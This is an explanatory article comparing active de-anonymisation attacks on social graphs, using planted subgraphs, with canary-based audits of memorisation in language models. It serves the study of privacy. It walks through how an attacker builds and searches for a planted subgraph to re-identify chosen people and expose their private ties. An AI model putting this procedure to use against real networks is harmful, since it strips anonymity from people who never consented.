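# Planted subgraphs in anonymised social networks and canaries in language-model training data: what carries over and what does not

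## What are a planted subgraph and a canary, and why compare them?

A planted subgraph is a small group of accounts, joined by a recognisable pattern of links, that someone creates in a social network before its operator releases an anonymised copy. A canary is a random sequence that someone inserts into a language model's training data to test whether the trained model retains it. Both are *planted signatures*, patterns that someone puts into data before release to recognise them afterwards. The network's operator and the model's developer are both *data holders*, who keep the original data and release something made from it.

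*Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?* (Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg, 2007) showed how an attacker can use a planted subgraph to identify chosen people in a network without names. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced canaries as a test for developers of text models. The two lines of work developed largely separately, one around the publication of network data and the other within machine learning. The methods are worth comparing because both follow the same steps in the same order, so a question about one, such as how long the random pattern must be or whether the data holder can spot it, also applies to the other.

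### Social graphs and the removal of names

A social graph represents people as points, called *nodes*, and the ties between them as lines, called *edges*. A node's *degree* is the number of edges that meet at it. Backstrom and colleagues use e-mail as their example. Each node is an address, and an edge joins two addresses if one has sent the other at least a certain number of messages or lists the other in its address book. The graph leaves out everything else, including the text and dates of the messages.

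To share such a graph with researchers, a data holder typically replaces each name with a random label and leaves every edge in place. This is called naive anonymisation. Mauw, Ramírez-Cruz and Trujillo-Rasua (2020), in *Preventing active re-identification attacks on social graphs via sybil subgraph obfuscation*, describe it as a one-to-one relabelling of the nodes, in which two labels share an edge exactly when the two people they stand for did. The data holder keeps the structure intact because researchers use it to study how many steps separate two people, how tightly groups cluster, or how news and disease spread. Researchers don't need to know who anyone is to measure these things, but altering the edges would change the results.

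Backstrom and colleagues compare the hope behind this practice to receiving the complete social network of Mars with the true Martian names, which would mean nothing to a reader on Earth. But readers of a real network know things about its members. Suppose a colleague of Anna's knows that she has exactly 214 contacts, and the released graph has a single node of degree 214. The colleague can then identify Anna's node without seeing her name. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, says that "pseudonymisation" is now the more accurate word for removing names, and cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex together singled out 87.1% of respondents in the 1990 US census. The pattern of a person's ties in a social graph can identify them in the same way.

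Anna's colleague is a *passive* attacker, who only studies what the data holder releases. An *active* attacker changes the network before the release. Backstrom and colleagues borrow the distinction from codebreaking, where an adversary may only observe messages or may try to influence them to make them easier to decipher. In their active attack, the attacker opens a few *planted accounts*, links them to one another at random, and links them to the *targets*, the people whose nodes the attacker wants to identify. After finding the random pattern in the released graph, the attacker can follow the links from the planted accounts to the targets. The attacker can then learn whether an edge connects two targets, which is private information.

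An active attacker can target anyone in the network. In the passive attack that Backstrom and colleagues studied, a user works with a few friends to find their own nodes in the released data. The group can target only people they already have ties to, but they do nothing before the release that anyone could notice. Backstrom and colleagues also describe a "semi-passive" attack, in which existing users open no new accounts and only add a few links to the people they are targeting.

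### Language models and what they retain

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the start of a text, it returns a probability for every possible next token: after "Mary had a little", a good model of English gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the rule for a whole text of *n* tokens, which is to multiply the probability of each token given those before it:

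$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The logarithm of this product is the *log-likelihood* of the text. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and its base-2 logarithm is −6. With the sign reversed, this becomes the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text: six bits in all, or two bits per token. Carlini and colleagues call the total "log-perplexity". (The perplexity of the textbooks is a different quantity, because it corrects for length.)

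Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce the average loss on the training text. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a new and usually much smaller dataset, after the model has learned from a large amount of general text. Private data often enters at this stage. For example, in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on e-mails from the Enron corporation.

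Training lowers a model's loss on the sequences in its training data, so it can leave a trace of them in the model. But a low loss alone is weak evidence that a sequence was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English will assign a lower loss to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. A fair comparison needs sequences of the same kind, so an auditor draws canaries at random from a fixed distribution and keeps some of them, the *control canaries*, out of the training data.

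An example from Carlini and colleagues helps to distinguish three notions that are easily confused. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result.

*Memorisation* is a property of the model. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) says that a model has memorised a training sequence if it gives that sequence an unusually high probability that general predictability does not explain. Here that would mean giving 078-05-1120 a far higher probability than other numbers of the same form.

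*Membership inference* means judging whether a record was in the training data when one already has the whole record, such as the sentence with its number included. The answer can be sensitive. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on the letters of patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a certain letter was among them learns that patient's diagnosis.

*Extraction* recovers content that the person doing it did not have. Carlini and colleagues gave their model the words "My social security number is 078-" and repeatedly took the most likely next character, which produced the remaining digits.

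Extraction is the most demanding task. Mitchell and colleagues, who call it reconstruction, treat membership inference as easier, and Cooper and colleagues found that a model can memorise a passage yet be very unlikely to produce it. When they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on passages from books, a generation probability just above 10<sup>−27</sup> was in some cases enough to support a claim of memorisation, although nobody could sample from the model often enough to see such a passage appear.

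### Hits and false alarms

A test for a signature can miss one that is present or report one that is absent. The *true positive rate* is the share of cases with the signature in which the test reports it, and the *false positive rate* is the share of cases without the signature in which the test still reports it. For the graph attacker, a false positive means mistaking an unrelated group of nodes for the planted accounts, and so mistaking strangers for the targets.

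In a canary audit, the control canaries supply the false positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues insert 3,000 canaries and keep 3,000 controls. They score each one by its log-likelihood under the fine-tuned model minus its log-likelihood under the model before fine-tuning, which corrects for text that was already easy to predict. The auditor picks a threshold and counts every score above it as a "yes". Suppose 1,500 of the inserted canaries and 30 of the controls pass. The true positive rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 1%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate.

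A test by Cooper and colleagues on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, shows how much the controls matter. They gave the model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word for ten tokens. It did so for 7.54% of the passages in its training data, and for comparable passages from outside that data at about 24% of that rate. So roughly a quarter of the apparent hits came from text that a capable model can guess.

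### Differential privacy

There is a mathematical definition that limits how well any such test can do. Let *M* be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a release, such as a graph, a table or a trained model. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies *differential privacy* with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible releases,

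$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from the procedure's own randomness, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When δ is zero, one record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference. At ε = 1 the maximum factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000.

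Cyffers illustrates ε with a survey technique from 1965 for asking embarrassing questions. In its usual form, the respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. The recorded answer is true with probability 3/4 and false with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. People trusted this level of protection, although many researchers call ε "small" only when it is below 1.

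*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) translates ε into a limit on how confident an observer can become that a record was in the training data. If the observer starts at even odds and δ is zero, seeing the model can raise that probability to at most 1/(1 + e<sup>−ε</sup>). The maximum is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 75% for the coin-flip survey's ε. For ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is almost no limit. The maximum also depends on the starting probability: at the survey's ε, an observer who starts at 1% can reach only about 3%.

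In the definition, let *S* be the set of releases on which a test returns "yes". With δ at zero, the true positive rate can be at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the false positive rate, so a test whose actual rates are 50% and 1% rules out any ε below the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9. An auditor has only estimates of the two rates and needs statistical methods to derive a sound bound from them. Fatima, Limnios and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators*, apply this reasoning to procedures that release artificial graphs in place of the real one.

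What counts as "one record" depends on the data. For a language model it is usually one training example. For a graph it may be a single edge, as in Fatima and colleagues' work, or a person together with all of that person's edges, which is a much stronger requirement. Naive anonymisation does not meet even the single-edge requirement. A relabelled copy has as many edges as the original, so anyone who counts them can tell a graph from its neighbour with one edge fewer. No finite ε allows an outcome to be certain for one graph and impossible for the other. Backstrom and colleagues ended their paper by referring readers to differential privacy, which Dwork had helped to introduce the year before. NIST, the US standards agency, now describes it as a relatively mature technology, in use at large technology companies and the Census Bureau.

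### The steps in common

Mauw and colleagues present the active attack on a social graph as a game in three moves: the attacker inserts accounts and links, the data holder relabels and releases the graph, and the attacker guesses which label belongs to which target. The attacker's two moves can be divided further to give five steps in all, and each step has a counterpart in the kind of canary audit that Mitchell and colleagues run.

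| Step | Planted subgraph | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a random pattern | The attacker decides at random which planted accounts to link to one another | The auditor draws random sequences and sets some aside as controls |
| Put it in before release | The attacker opens the accounts, links them as decided and links them to the targets | The auditor adds the other sequences to the training data, once or several times |
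| Receive the released object | A graph with random labels for names | A trained model, or only the probabilities it returns |
| Search for the pattern | The attacker looks for nodes with the right links and degrees | The auditor scores the inserted canaries and the controls |
| Draw a conclusion | "These nodes are my targets, and these two know each other" | "This training procedure leaks at least this much" |

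The last row shows how the purposes differ. The graph attacker wants to learn about other people. The attacker made the planted accounts and has nothing to learn about them, so finding them again is useful only because they lead to the targets, who did not consent. Backstrom and colleagues note that research ethics or the service's own terms would forbid the attack in almost any imaginable setting.

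An auditor wants to measure how strongly a model memorises its training data, and commonly works for the data holder or with its consent. The canary stands in for a real secret, so the auditor can find out how easily one could leak without putting any at risk. Carlini and colleagues meant their test to help developers choose between training methods, having seen two models of almost equal accuracy differ greatly in how strongly they memorised a canary. They also describe its use on Smart Compose, the Google feature that completes sentences as people write e-mail. Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting canaries into the training run of the model that the developer means to deploy, since that is the model whose leakage matters.

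## How does a planted subgraph lead an attacker to chosen people?

In the released graph, the attacker can recognise the planted accounts only by their links, among perhaps millions of other nodes. Finding them is the hard part, because once the attacker has found them, every target is one link away.

The attacker also has to design the pattern before seeing the graph, and so cannot check whether the same pattern already occurs in it. Backstrom and colleagues address this by deciding the pattern's links with coin flips, which makes a coincidental copy improbable in any network. They give two versions of the attack. The walk-based attack is fast and reaches many targets, and *Robust active attacks on social graphs* (Mauw, Ramírez-Cruz and Trujillo-Rasua, 2018) describes it as the most widely studied. The cut-based attack needs fewer accounts in theory but takes much more computation.

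### What has to go right

In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker opens *k* accounts, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>k</sub>, one for each target. The attacker links each account to its target and flips a fair coin for each pair of accounts to decide whether to link them. When the graph is published, the attacker finds the planted accounts, follows each one's single outside link to its target, and checks which targets share an edge. The attacker also learns which targets have no recorded tie.

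Backstrom and colleagues set three conditions for success. One is uniqueness, which means that no other set of *k* nodes is *isomorphic* to the planted set. Two sets are isomorphic if their nodes can be paired off so that any two nodes in one set are linked exactly when their partners in the other are linked. If a second copy exists, the attacker may start from the wrong one and reach the wrong people.

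The attacker must also find the pattern in a reasonable time. Finding a small graph inside a large one is computationally hard in general. Trying every ordered choice of seven nodes out of 4.4 million would take about 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> attempts.

Finally, the pattern must have no internal symmetry (no non-trivial *automorphism*), meaning that no rearrangement of its nodes leaves all the links in place. Suppose three planted accounts form a chain, *x*<sub>1</sub>–*x*<sub>2</sub>–*x*<sub>3</sub>. The chain looks the same from either end, so an attacker who finds it cannot tell *x*<sub>1</sub> from *x*<sub>3</sub>, or the target attached to *x*<sub>1</sub> from the target attached to *x*<sub>3</sub>. Large random graphs almost never have such a symmetry.

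An attacker learns less from planted accounts without knowing which is which. Estrada-Moreno, Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *On the $(k,\ell)$-multiset anonymity measure for social graphs*, consider a cube-shaped network with a node at each corner. If two planted accounts are at opposite corners, an attacker who can tell them apart can split the other six nodes into two groups of three, those nearer the first account and those nearer the second. To an attacker who can't, all six look alike, because each is one step from one account and two steps from the other. Estrada-Moreno and colleagues argue that privacy measures should assume this weaker attacker when a data holder has altered some links before release, since the alterations make it hard to tell which planted account is which. The attacker can still tell them apart if the data holder only replaces the names.

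### Building the subgraph

The full walk-based attack reaches more targets than there are accounts and gives the later search more to go on. For a network of *n* nodes, the attacker builds the subgraph in four steps:

1. Open *k* accounts, with *k* a little more than 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n*, and put them in a fixed order. For each account, choose an *outside degree*, the number of links it will have to nodes that are not planted. Backstrom and colleagues drew these numbers at random from a range such as 10 to 20.
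2. Give each target a *fingerprint*, a set of planted accounts different from every other target's, and link the target to exactly those accounts. In the theoretical version a fingerprint contains at most three accounts.
3. Add links from the planted accounts to other people until every account has its chosen outside degree, making sure that nobody else ends up with a target's fingerprint.
4. Link *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> to *x*<sub>3</sub>, and so on to *x*<sub>k</sub>. For every other pair of planted accounts, flip a fair coin and add a link if it lands heads.

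Mauw, Ramírez-Cruz and Trujillo-Rasua illustrate fingerprints with three planted accounts and two targets, E and F. The attacker links E to accounts 2 and 3, and F to account 1. In the released graph, the node attached to accounts 2 and 3 but not to 1 must be E, and the attacker can then learn that E and F are friends.

Seven accounts have 127 non-empty subsets, so their fingerprints could in principle distinguish 127 people. In practice, the attacker runs out of links before subsets, because a fingerprint of three accounts uses three outside links. With about log *n* accounts and about log *n* outside links for each, the number of people the attacker can target grows in proportion to (log *n*)<sup>2</sup>.

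The path in step 4 gives the attacker a route to follow when looking for the accounts later. The attacker no longer flips a coin for the *k* − 1 pairs along the path, so the subgraph is less random, but the loss is small.

The attacker only opens accounts and sends messages or adds contacts, as any user might, without breaking into any system. By the end, the attacker has a private record, which the data holder lacks, of the order of the accounts, the links among them, the total degree of each and the fingerprint of every target.

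### Searching the released graph

The attacker looks for a path of *k* nodes that matches this record, starting from every node with the same degree as *x*<sub>1</sub>. From each of these, the search moves to the neighbours that could be *x*<sub>2</sub>, then to their neighbours that could be *x*<sub>3</sub>, and so on.

A node must pass two tests to take the next place on the path. In the *degree test*, its total degree must equal that of the planted account it would stand for. In the *internal-structure test*, its edges to nodes already on the path must be exactly those in the record. If no neighbour passes both tests, the attacker abandons that branch.

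The partial paths form a *search tree*. Its first level holds the possible starting nodes, its second level holds the nodes that could come next, and a branch that reaches level *k* is a complete match. If exactly one branch reaches that level, the attacker has found the planted accounts and knows their order.

A small example shows the whole procedure. An attacker wants to know how Ben, Carla and Dev are connected, and opens five accounts. Five accounts make ten pairs. The path settles four of them and coins settle the other six, of which say only *x*<sub>1</sub>–*x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>–*x*<sub>5</sub> come up heads. The attacker links Ben to *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, Carla to *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>, and Dev to *x*<sub>4</sub> and *x*<sub>5</sub>. Then *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>5</sub> each get one more link, to four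 different strangers. Every target now has two planted neighbours and every stranger has one, so nobody shares a target's fingerprint. The attacker's record looks like this:

| Account | Links to earlier accounts | Outside links | Total degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | none | 2 | 4 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> | 3 | 6 |
| *x*<sub>3</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> | 2 | 5 |
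| *x*<sub>4</sub> | *x*<sub>3</sub> | 1 | 3 |
| *x*<sub>5</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>4</sub> | 2 | 4 |

In the released graph, three nodes have degree 4: numbers 17, 58 and 203. The attacker tries each as *x*<sub>1</sub>.

Node 17 has one neighbour of degree 6, node 75. But no neighbour of 75 has both degree 5 and a link to 17, so this branch ends. Node 58 also has one neighbour of degree 6, node 41. The only neighbour of 41 with degree 5 is node 96, which has no link to 58, so this branch ends too.

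Node 203 likewise leads to 41 and then to 96, and this time 96 has links to both earlier nodes, as *x*<sub>3</sub> should. The next node must be a neighbour of 96 with degree 3 and no link to 203 or 41. Nodes 12 and 150 both have the right degree, but 150 has a link to 41, which leaves 12. The last must be a neighbour of 12 with degree 4, a link to 41 and no link to 203 or 96. Only node 58 fits. (It turned up earlier as a false start because *x*<sub>5</sub> happens to have the same degree as *x*<sub>1</sub>.)

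The planted accounts are therefore nodes 203, 41, 96, 12 and 58, in that order, and the search tree had nine entries. The attacker now uses the fingerprints to find the targets. Outside the planted set, only node 88 is linked to 203 and 41 and to no other planted account, so it is Ben. Node 150 is Carla because its only links to planted accounts are to 41 and 96, and node 9 is identified as Dev in the same way. Nodes 88 and 150 share an edge, but neither has an edge to node 9, so Ben and Carla know each other and neither has a tie to Dev. Carla's node has degree 3, and two of its links go to planted accounts, so Ben is her only contact in the network apart from those accounts.

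The degree test saved time here and also ruled out a wrong match. The six links among the five accounts are symmetric, so swapping *x*<sub>2</sub> with *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> with *x*<sub>5</sub> leaves every link in place. The internal-structure test alone would therefore also have accepted the order 203, 96, 41, 58, 12. An attacker who used that order would have looked for Ben among the neighbours of 203 and 96 and found nobody. Node 96 failed as *x*<sub>2</sub> only because its degree is 5. No other choice of links among the five accounts would have helped, because every graph of two to five nodes has some symmetry, and at least six nodes are needed to avoid it.

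### Why a second copy is unlikely

With enough accounts, the internal links alone make the pattern unique, as Backstrom and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.1. The theorem applies to any graph on *n* − *k* nodes, with *k* new nodes attached to it in any way. A path links the new nodes, and a fair coin flip decides whether to link each other pair of them. If *k* is at least (2 + δ) log<sub>2</sub> *n*, for some fixed δ greater than zero, then the chance that any other set of nodes in the whole graph has the same pattern of internal links goes to zero as *n* grows.

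The theorem holds for any host network, whether sparse or dense, clustered or random, because the only randomness is in the attacker's coin flips.

Most of the reasoning can be seen by considering only copies that share no node with the planted set. An ordered list of *k* nodes from the rest of the graph is such a copy if the links among them match those among *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub>, in order. Of the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of planted accounts, the path fixes *k* − 1, and the attacker decides the other (*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)/2 by coin flips. These flips are independent of the links among the listed nodes, so each flip agrees with what is already there with probability 1/2. The whole list therefore matches with probability at most 2<sup>−(*k*−1)(*k*−2)/2</sup>.

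There are fewer than *n*<sup>k</sup> such lists. The chance that at least one of many events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the *union bound*. So

$$\Pr[\text{a disjoint copy exists}] < n^k \cdot 2^{-(k-1)(k-2)/2}$$

The number of lists grows as 2 to the power *k* log<sub>2</sub> *n*, while the probability for each shrinks roughly as 2 to the power −*k*<sup>2</sup>/2. Their product falls below 1 once *k* passes about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n*.

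For a network of 4.4 million nodes, log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 22.07. At *k* = 47 accounts, the bound is 2<sup>1,037.2 − 1,035</sup>, or nearly 5, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound first falls below 1 at *k* = 48, where it is 2<sup>1,059.3 − 1,081</sup>, or about one in three million. If coin flips decided every link and there were no fixed path, the bound would fall below 1 at 46 accounts, so the attacker needs two more accounts because of the path.

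Kleinberg, in *Social Processes, Information Flow, and Anonymized Network Data*, traces this calculation to a 1947 result of Paul Erdős, who used it to show that some graphs of *n* nodes contain no group of more than about 2 log *n* nodes that are all linked to one another or all unlinked. Erdős applied it to a fixed pattern in a random graph, but it also works for the attacker's random pattern in a fixed graph.

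The longer part of the proof deals with false copies that overlap the planted subgraph, such as one made of most of the planted accounts plus a few outsiders. These are harder to rule out because the shared accounts match automatically. Suppose one outsider replaces one planted account and the others keep their places. The outsider must have the same links to the others as the account it replaced, which means matching about *k* coin flips. If *k* is a little above 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n*, the probability of this is roughly 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. There are only about *n* times *k* combinations of outsider and replaced account, so a false copy of this kind is unlikely.

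But a false copy could also move the remaining accounts, for example by shifting every account one place along the path and adding an outsider at the end. Backstrom and colleagues rule this out by showing that, with high probability, a random pattern contains no two separate groups of more than about 4 log<sub>2</sub> *k* accounts with the same internal links. Any false copy must therefore leave nearly all the shared accounts in their original places, and an argument like the one for a single outsider then applies.

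"Nearly all" holds only for very large networks. The constants in the proof allow more than 16 log<sub>2</sub> *k* accounts to be out of place. At *k* = 48 that is about 89 accounts, which is more than the total of 48. So for a network of 4.4 million, the figure of 48 comes from the disjoint case alone, and the full proof does not establish it. The number of accounts an attacker needs in a real network has to be found by experiment.

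The uniqueness proof does not use the degree test, so the attacker could still recognise a large enough pattern by its internal links even if strangers had linked to the planted accounts and changed their total degrees without the attacker's knowledge. This requires the degrees to stay fairly small and the fingerprints to stay distinct. Backstrom and colleagues also report that several attackers can plant subgraphs in the same network at once and, with high probability, all succeed.

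### Why the search does not explode

Even if the planted subgraph is unique, the attacker can find it in practice only if the search does not have to follow too many partial matches. By Theorem 2.2, for every ε greater than zero, with high probability the search tree has at most on the order of *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> entries, so it grows only slightly faster than the network.

The same coin flips explain this. Let *d* be the highest degree of any planted account. A partial path can continue to at most *d* neighbours, since a node with a higher degree would have failed the degree test. A wrong node can take place *m* on the path only if it matches *m* − 2 coin flips, so on average step *m* multiplies the number of false paths by at most *d*/2<sup>*m*−2</sup>. However large *d* is, this factor soon falls below 1, and the false paths then die out quickly.

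With *d* = 60, the factor stays above 1 until the eighth account, and by the seventh the bound allows about 1.4 million false paths for every starting node. That bound uses degrees only to exclude nodes with more than 60 links. The actual search requires an exact degree match at every step, which keeps the search manageable when the attacker has only a handful of accounts.

### Seven accounts among 4.4 million

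Backstrom and colleagues tried the attack on the friendship network of the blogging site LiveJournal, using a crawl from February 2006. The network's largest connected part had 4.4 million nodes and 77 million edges, or about 35 links per person. One LiveJournal user can list another as a friend without being listed in return, but the researchers ignored the direction of the links, which makes the attack harder.

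The network's users had chosen to make their links public, and the experimenters simulated anonymisation by deleting the names. They added the planted accounts to their own copy of the data, so they never had to open accounts on the live site or keep them from being removed. The experiment tests whether an attacker can find a planted pattern in a graph with the structure of a real social network, but not how practical it is to plant one.

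They drew each account's outside degree at random, from 10 to 20 in one series of trials and from 20 to 60 in another. They then added targets one at a time, giving each the smallest fingerprint still available among accounts with unused links, until they could add no more. Any remaining links went to random people. A trial counted as a success if the search found exactly one match.

Seven accounts were enough for a high success rate in both series, far fewer than the 48 needed for the union bound to work. The range of degrees had little effect on the success rate but a large effect on the number of people exposed, with an average of 34 targets for the lower range and 70 for the higher. The attacker learns whether a link exists between each pair of targets, so 70 targets give 70 × 69/2 = 2,415 pairs, while 34 give 561.

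The links among the seven accounts did not make them unique. Up to relabelling, there are 734 ways of linking seven nodes that include a path through all of them. (Backstrom and colleagues call these "Hamiltonian graphs", a term that usually requires a closed loop, but 734 is the count for a path given in *Number of simple traceable graphs on n nodes*, an entry in OEIS, an online catalogue of integer sequences.) Every one of the 734 occurred somewhere in LiveJournal. Whichever links the coin flips produced, a copy of the pattern was already there, and the attacker could pick out the right one only because its nodes also had the right degrees in the right order. The question of how seven accounts can carry enough bits of information for this comes up again with the length of canaries.

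The search was also fast. With outside degrees from 10 to 20, an average of about 70,000 nodes had the same degree as *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the attacker had to try each of them as a starting point. The whole search tree typically had about 90,000 entries, with only about 20,000 beyond the first level, so most false starts ended immediately.

These success rates were measured on LiveJournal and describe only that network. Theorem 2.1 covers every network, but it requires the attacker to plant many more accounts. An attacker who plants only seven accounts relies on degrees in the target network being as varied as they were on LiveJournal.

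### The cut-based attack

The walk-based attack needs on the order of log *n* accounts to be sure of working in any network. Backstrom and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that any active attack needs at least on the order of √log *n* accounts if its pattern has to be unique regardless of the network and the targets.

A rough count makes a limit of this size plausible. There are at most 2<sup>*k*(*k*−1)/2</sup> ways of linking *k* accounts. For seven accounts this is about 2.1 million, and a separate copy of each would take up 14.7 million nodes. A network of 100 million could therefore contain every possible pattern already. To rule this out, *k*<sup>2</sup>/2 has to be roughly as large as log<sub>2</sub> *n*. (The success of seven accounts on LiveJournal does not conflict with the limit, which concerns the least favourable network an attacker could meet.)

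The cut-based attack reaches this limit, up to a constant factor. It attaches the planted accounts to the rest of the network by so few links that the attacker can later separate them as a block. To find *b* targets, the attacker opens *k* = 3*b* + 3 accounts and links each pair of them with probability 1/2, with no fixed path. The attacker then links *b* of the accounts to a different target each. These are the only links between the planted accounts and the rest of the network.

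A *cut* is a set of links whose removal separates one part of a graph from another. Removing the *b* links to the targets cuts the planted accounts off from everyone else. Splitting the planted accounts from one another takes more links, because in a random graph of this kind each one is linked to about half the other planted accounts. With high probability, the smallest cut that splits the group isolates its least connected member, and that requires removing at least *k*/3 links, which is more than *b*.

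After the release, the attacker computes a *Gomory–Hu tree*, which connects all the nodes of the network and has a number on each edge. The smallest number on the tree route between two nodes is the minimum number of network links that must be removed to separate them. The attacker deletes every tree edge whose number is *b* or less, which splits the tree into pieces. Removing *b* links from the network cannot separate two nodes in the same piece. The planted accounts form one such piece on their own, so the attacker checks every piece with exactly *k* nodes against the recorded pattern, trying all possible orders of the nodes.

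Theorem 3.1 states that with high probability exactly one of these pieces matches, and that it is the planted set. Kleinberg explains the saving over the walk-based attack by counting candidates. Before the network falls apart, any *k* nodes could be a false copy, and there are almost *n*<sup>k</sup> ordered ways of choosing them. Afterwards there are at most *n*/*k* pieces of the right size. The coin flips now have to outweigh *n*/*k* candidates and the *k*! orders in which each could match, so the chance of a false copy is at most

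$$\frac{n}{k} \cdot k! \cdot 2^{-k(k-1)/2}$$

The last factor shrinks roughly as 2 to the power −*k*<sup>2</sup>/2. It mainly has to cancel a single factor of *n*, which it does once *k* is somewhat above √(2 log<sub>2</sub> *n*). The pieces do not overlap, so the long argument about partial copies is also unnecessary.

Backstrom and colleagues consider a network of 100 million nodes, with 12 planted accounts and 3 targets. A random graph on 12 nodes has about a 1/4 chance of having no symmetry and also needing at least four links removed to break it apart. The attacker therefore generates 100 random graphs in advance, at least one of which almost certainly has both properties, and picks one that does. There can be at most 8,333,333 pieces of size 12, and the formula gives a chance of a false copy below 6 in 100,000 for any one graph. Multiplying by 100, to allow for the attacker's choice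 among the graphs, gives at most 0.6%, so the attacker finds all three people with a probability of at least 99%. With 15 accounts, the chance of a false copy for any one graph falls to about 2 in 10 trillion.

For a network of this size, the union bound first falls below 1 at 57 accounts for the walk-based attack and at 12 for the cut-based attack. Even so, Backstrom and colleagues expect the walk-based attack to be more effective in practice. The cut-based attack requires computing a Gomory–Hu tree, which takes far longer than following short paths, although other researchers have done it on large web graphs. It also finds fewer people per account, since the number of targets grows in proportion to *k*, not *k*<sup>2</sup>. An attacker with a longer list of targets can divide it into groups, plant a separate subgraph for each, and still read off the links between people in different groups.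 But each of these subgraphs is a dense cluster joined to the rest of the network by only a few links. Such clusters are uncommon in real social networks, so a data holder who looked for them might find the accounts.

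## How does a canary show what a model has memorised?

A search for a planted subgraph either finds a match or doesn't, because the released graph contains every link the attacker made. A canary leaves a less definite trace, because training shifts the probabilities that a model assigns to text, and the auditor has to measure how far they have shifted towards the canary. Carlini and colleagues devised a measure of this called *exposure*.

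### The test

An auditor carries out the test in four steps:

1. Choose a *format*, which is a fixed text with blanks, and the set *R* of values that could fill them. If the format is "The random number is" followed by nine blank digits, *R* contains a billion values.
2. Draw one value at random from *R*, fill in the blanks, and add the sentence to the training data a set number of times. The auditor can insert some canaries once and others thousands of times, to see how memorisation grows with repetition.
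3. Train the model in exactly the same way as the final version. The architecture, the optimiser and the number of training steps can all change how much a model memorises.
4. Compute the model's loss on the canary and on the other values in *R*, and sort them from lowest to highest. The canary's place in this list is its *rank*.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on the Penn Treebank, the five megabytes of financial news mentioned earlier. They inserted "The random number is 281265017", and the trained model's loss on that sentence was 14.63 bits.

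As the example of "Mary had a little lamb" showed, a loss means little by itself, so it is more useful to compare the canary's loss with those of the other numbers that could have filled the same blanks. None of the billion had a lower loss than the canary. The second-lowest loss was 18.56 bits, for 281265117, which differs from the canary in one digit. The model therefore gave the canary about 15 times the probability of that number. The next few numbers were also slight variations on the canary.

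The comparison is fair only because the auditor drew the number at random. Round numbers are common in financial news, so if the auditor had deliberately picked 100000000, it could have ranked near the top of the list without being memorised. But if a model has never seen a randomly drawn canary, every rank is equally likely, and the chance of first place is one in a billion. This is true whatever the model has learned about numbers, because the argument relies only on the auditor's random draw. The uniqueness theorem for planted subgraphs likewise holds for any network because it relies only on the random choices of whoever plants the subgraph.

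### From rank to exposure

Exposure expresses the rank as a saving in guesses. Without the model, someone trying to guess a nine-digit canary would need about 500 million attempts on average, or |*R*|/2. With the model, they can try the values in order of increasing loss and will reach the canary after as many guesses as its rank. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these two numbers is log<sub>2</sub>|*R*| − log<sub>2</sub> rank − 1. Carlini and colleagues drop the constant to get

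$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

For nine digits, log<sub>2</sub>|*R*| is 29.9. A canary with rank 1 therefore has an exposure of 29.9 bits, the maximum for this format. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0, or 19.9 bits, and at rank 500 million it is 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed to find the canary.

Because Carlini and colleagues dropped the constant, a canary that the model has not memorised typically has an exposure of 1, not 0. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, works out what exposures to expect by chance. Over many such canaries, the median is 1, the mean is about 1.44, and a quarter have an exposure of 2 or more. A single canary with an exposure of 2 is therefore no evidence of memorisation. An exposure of 10 or more would arise by chance in only about one in 1,000 canaries.

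Researchers still use the formula unchanged. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

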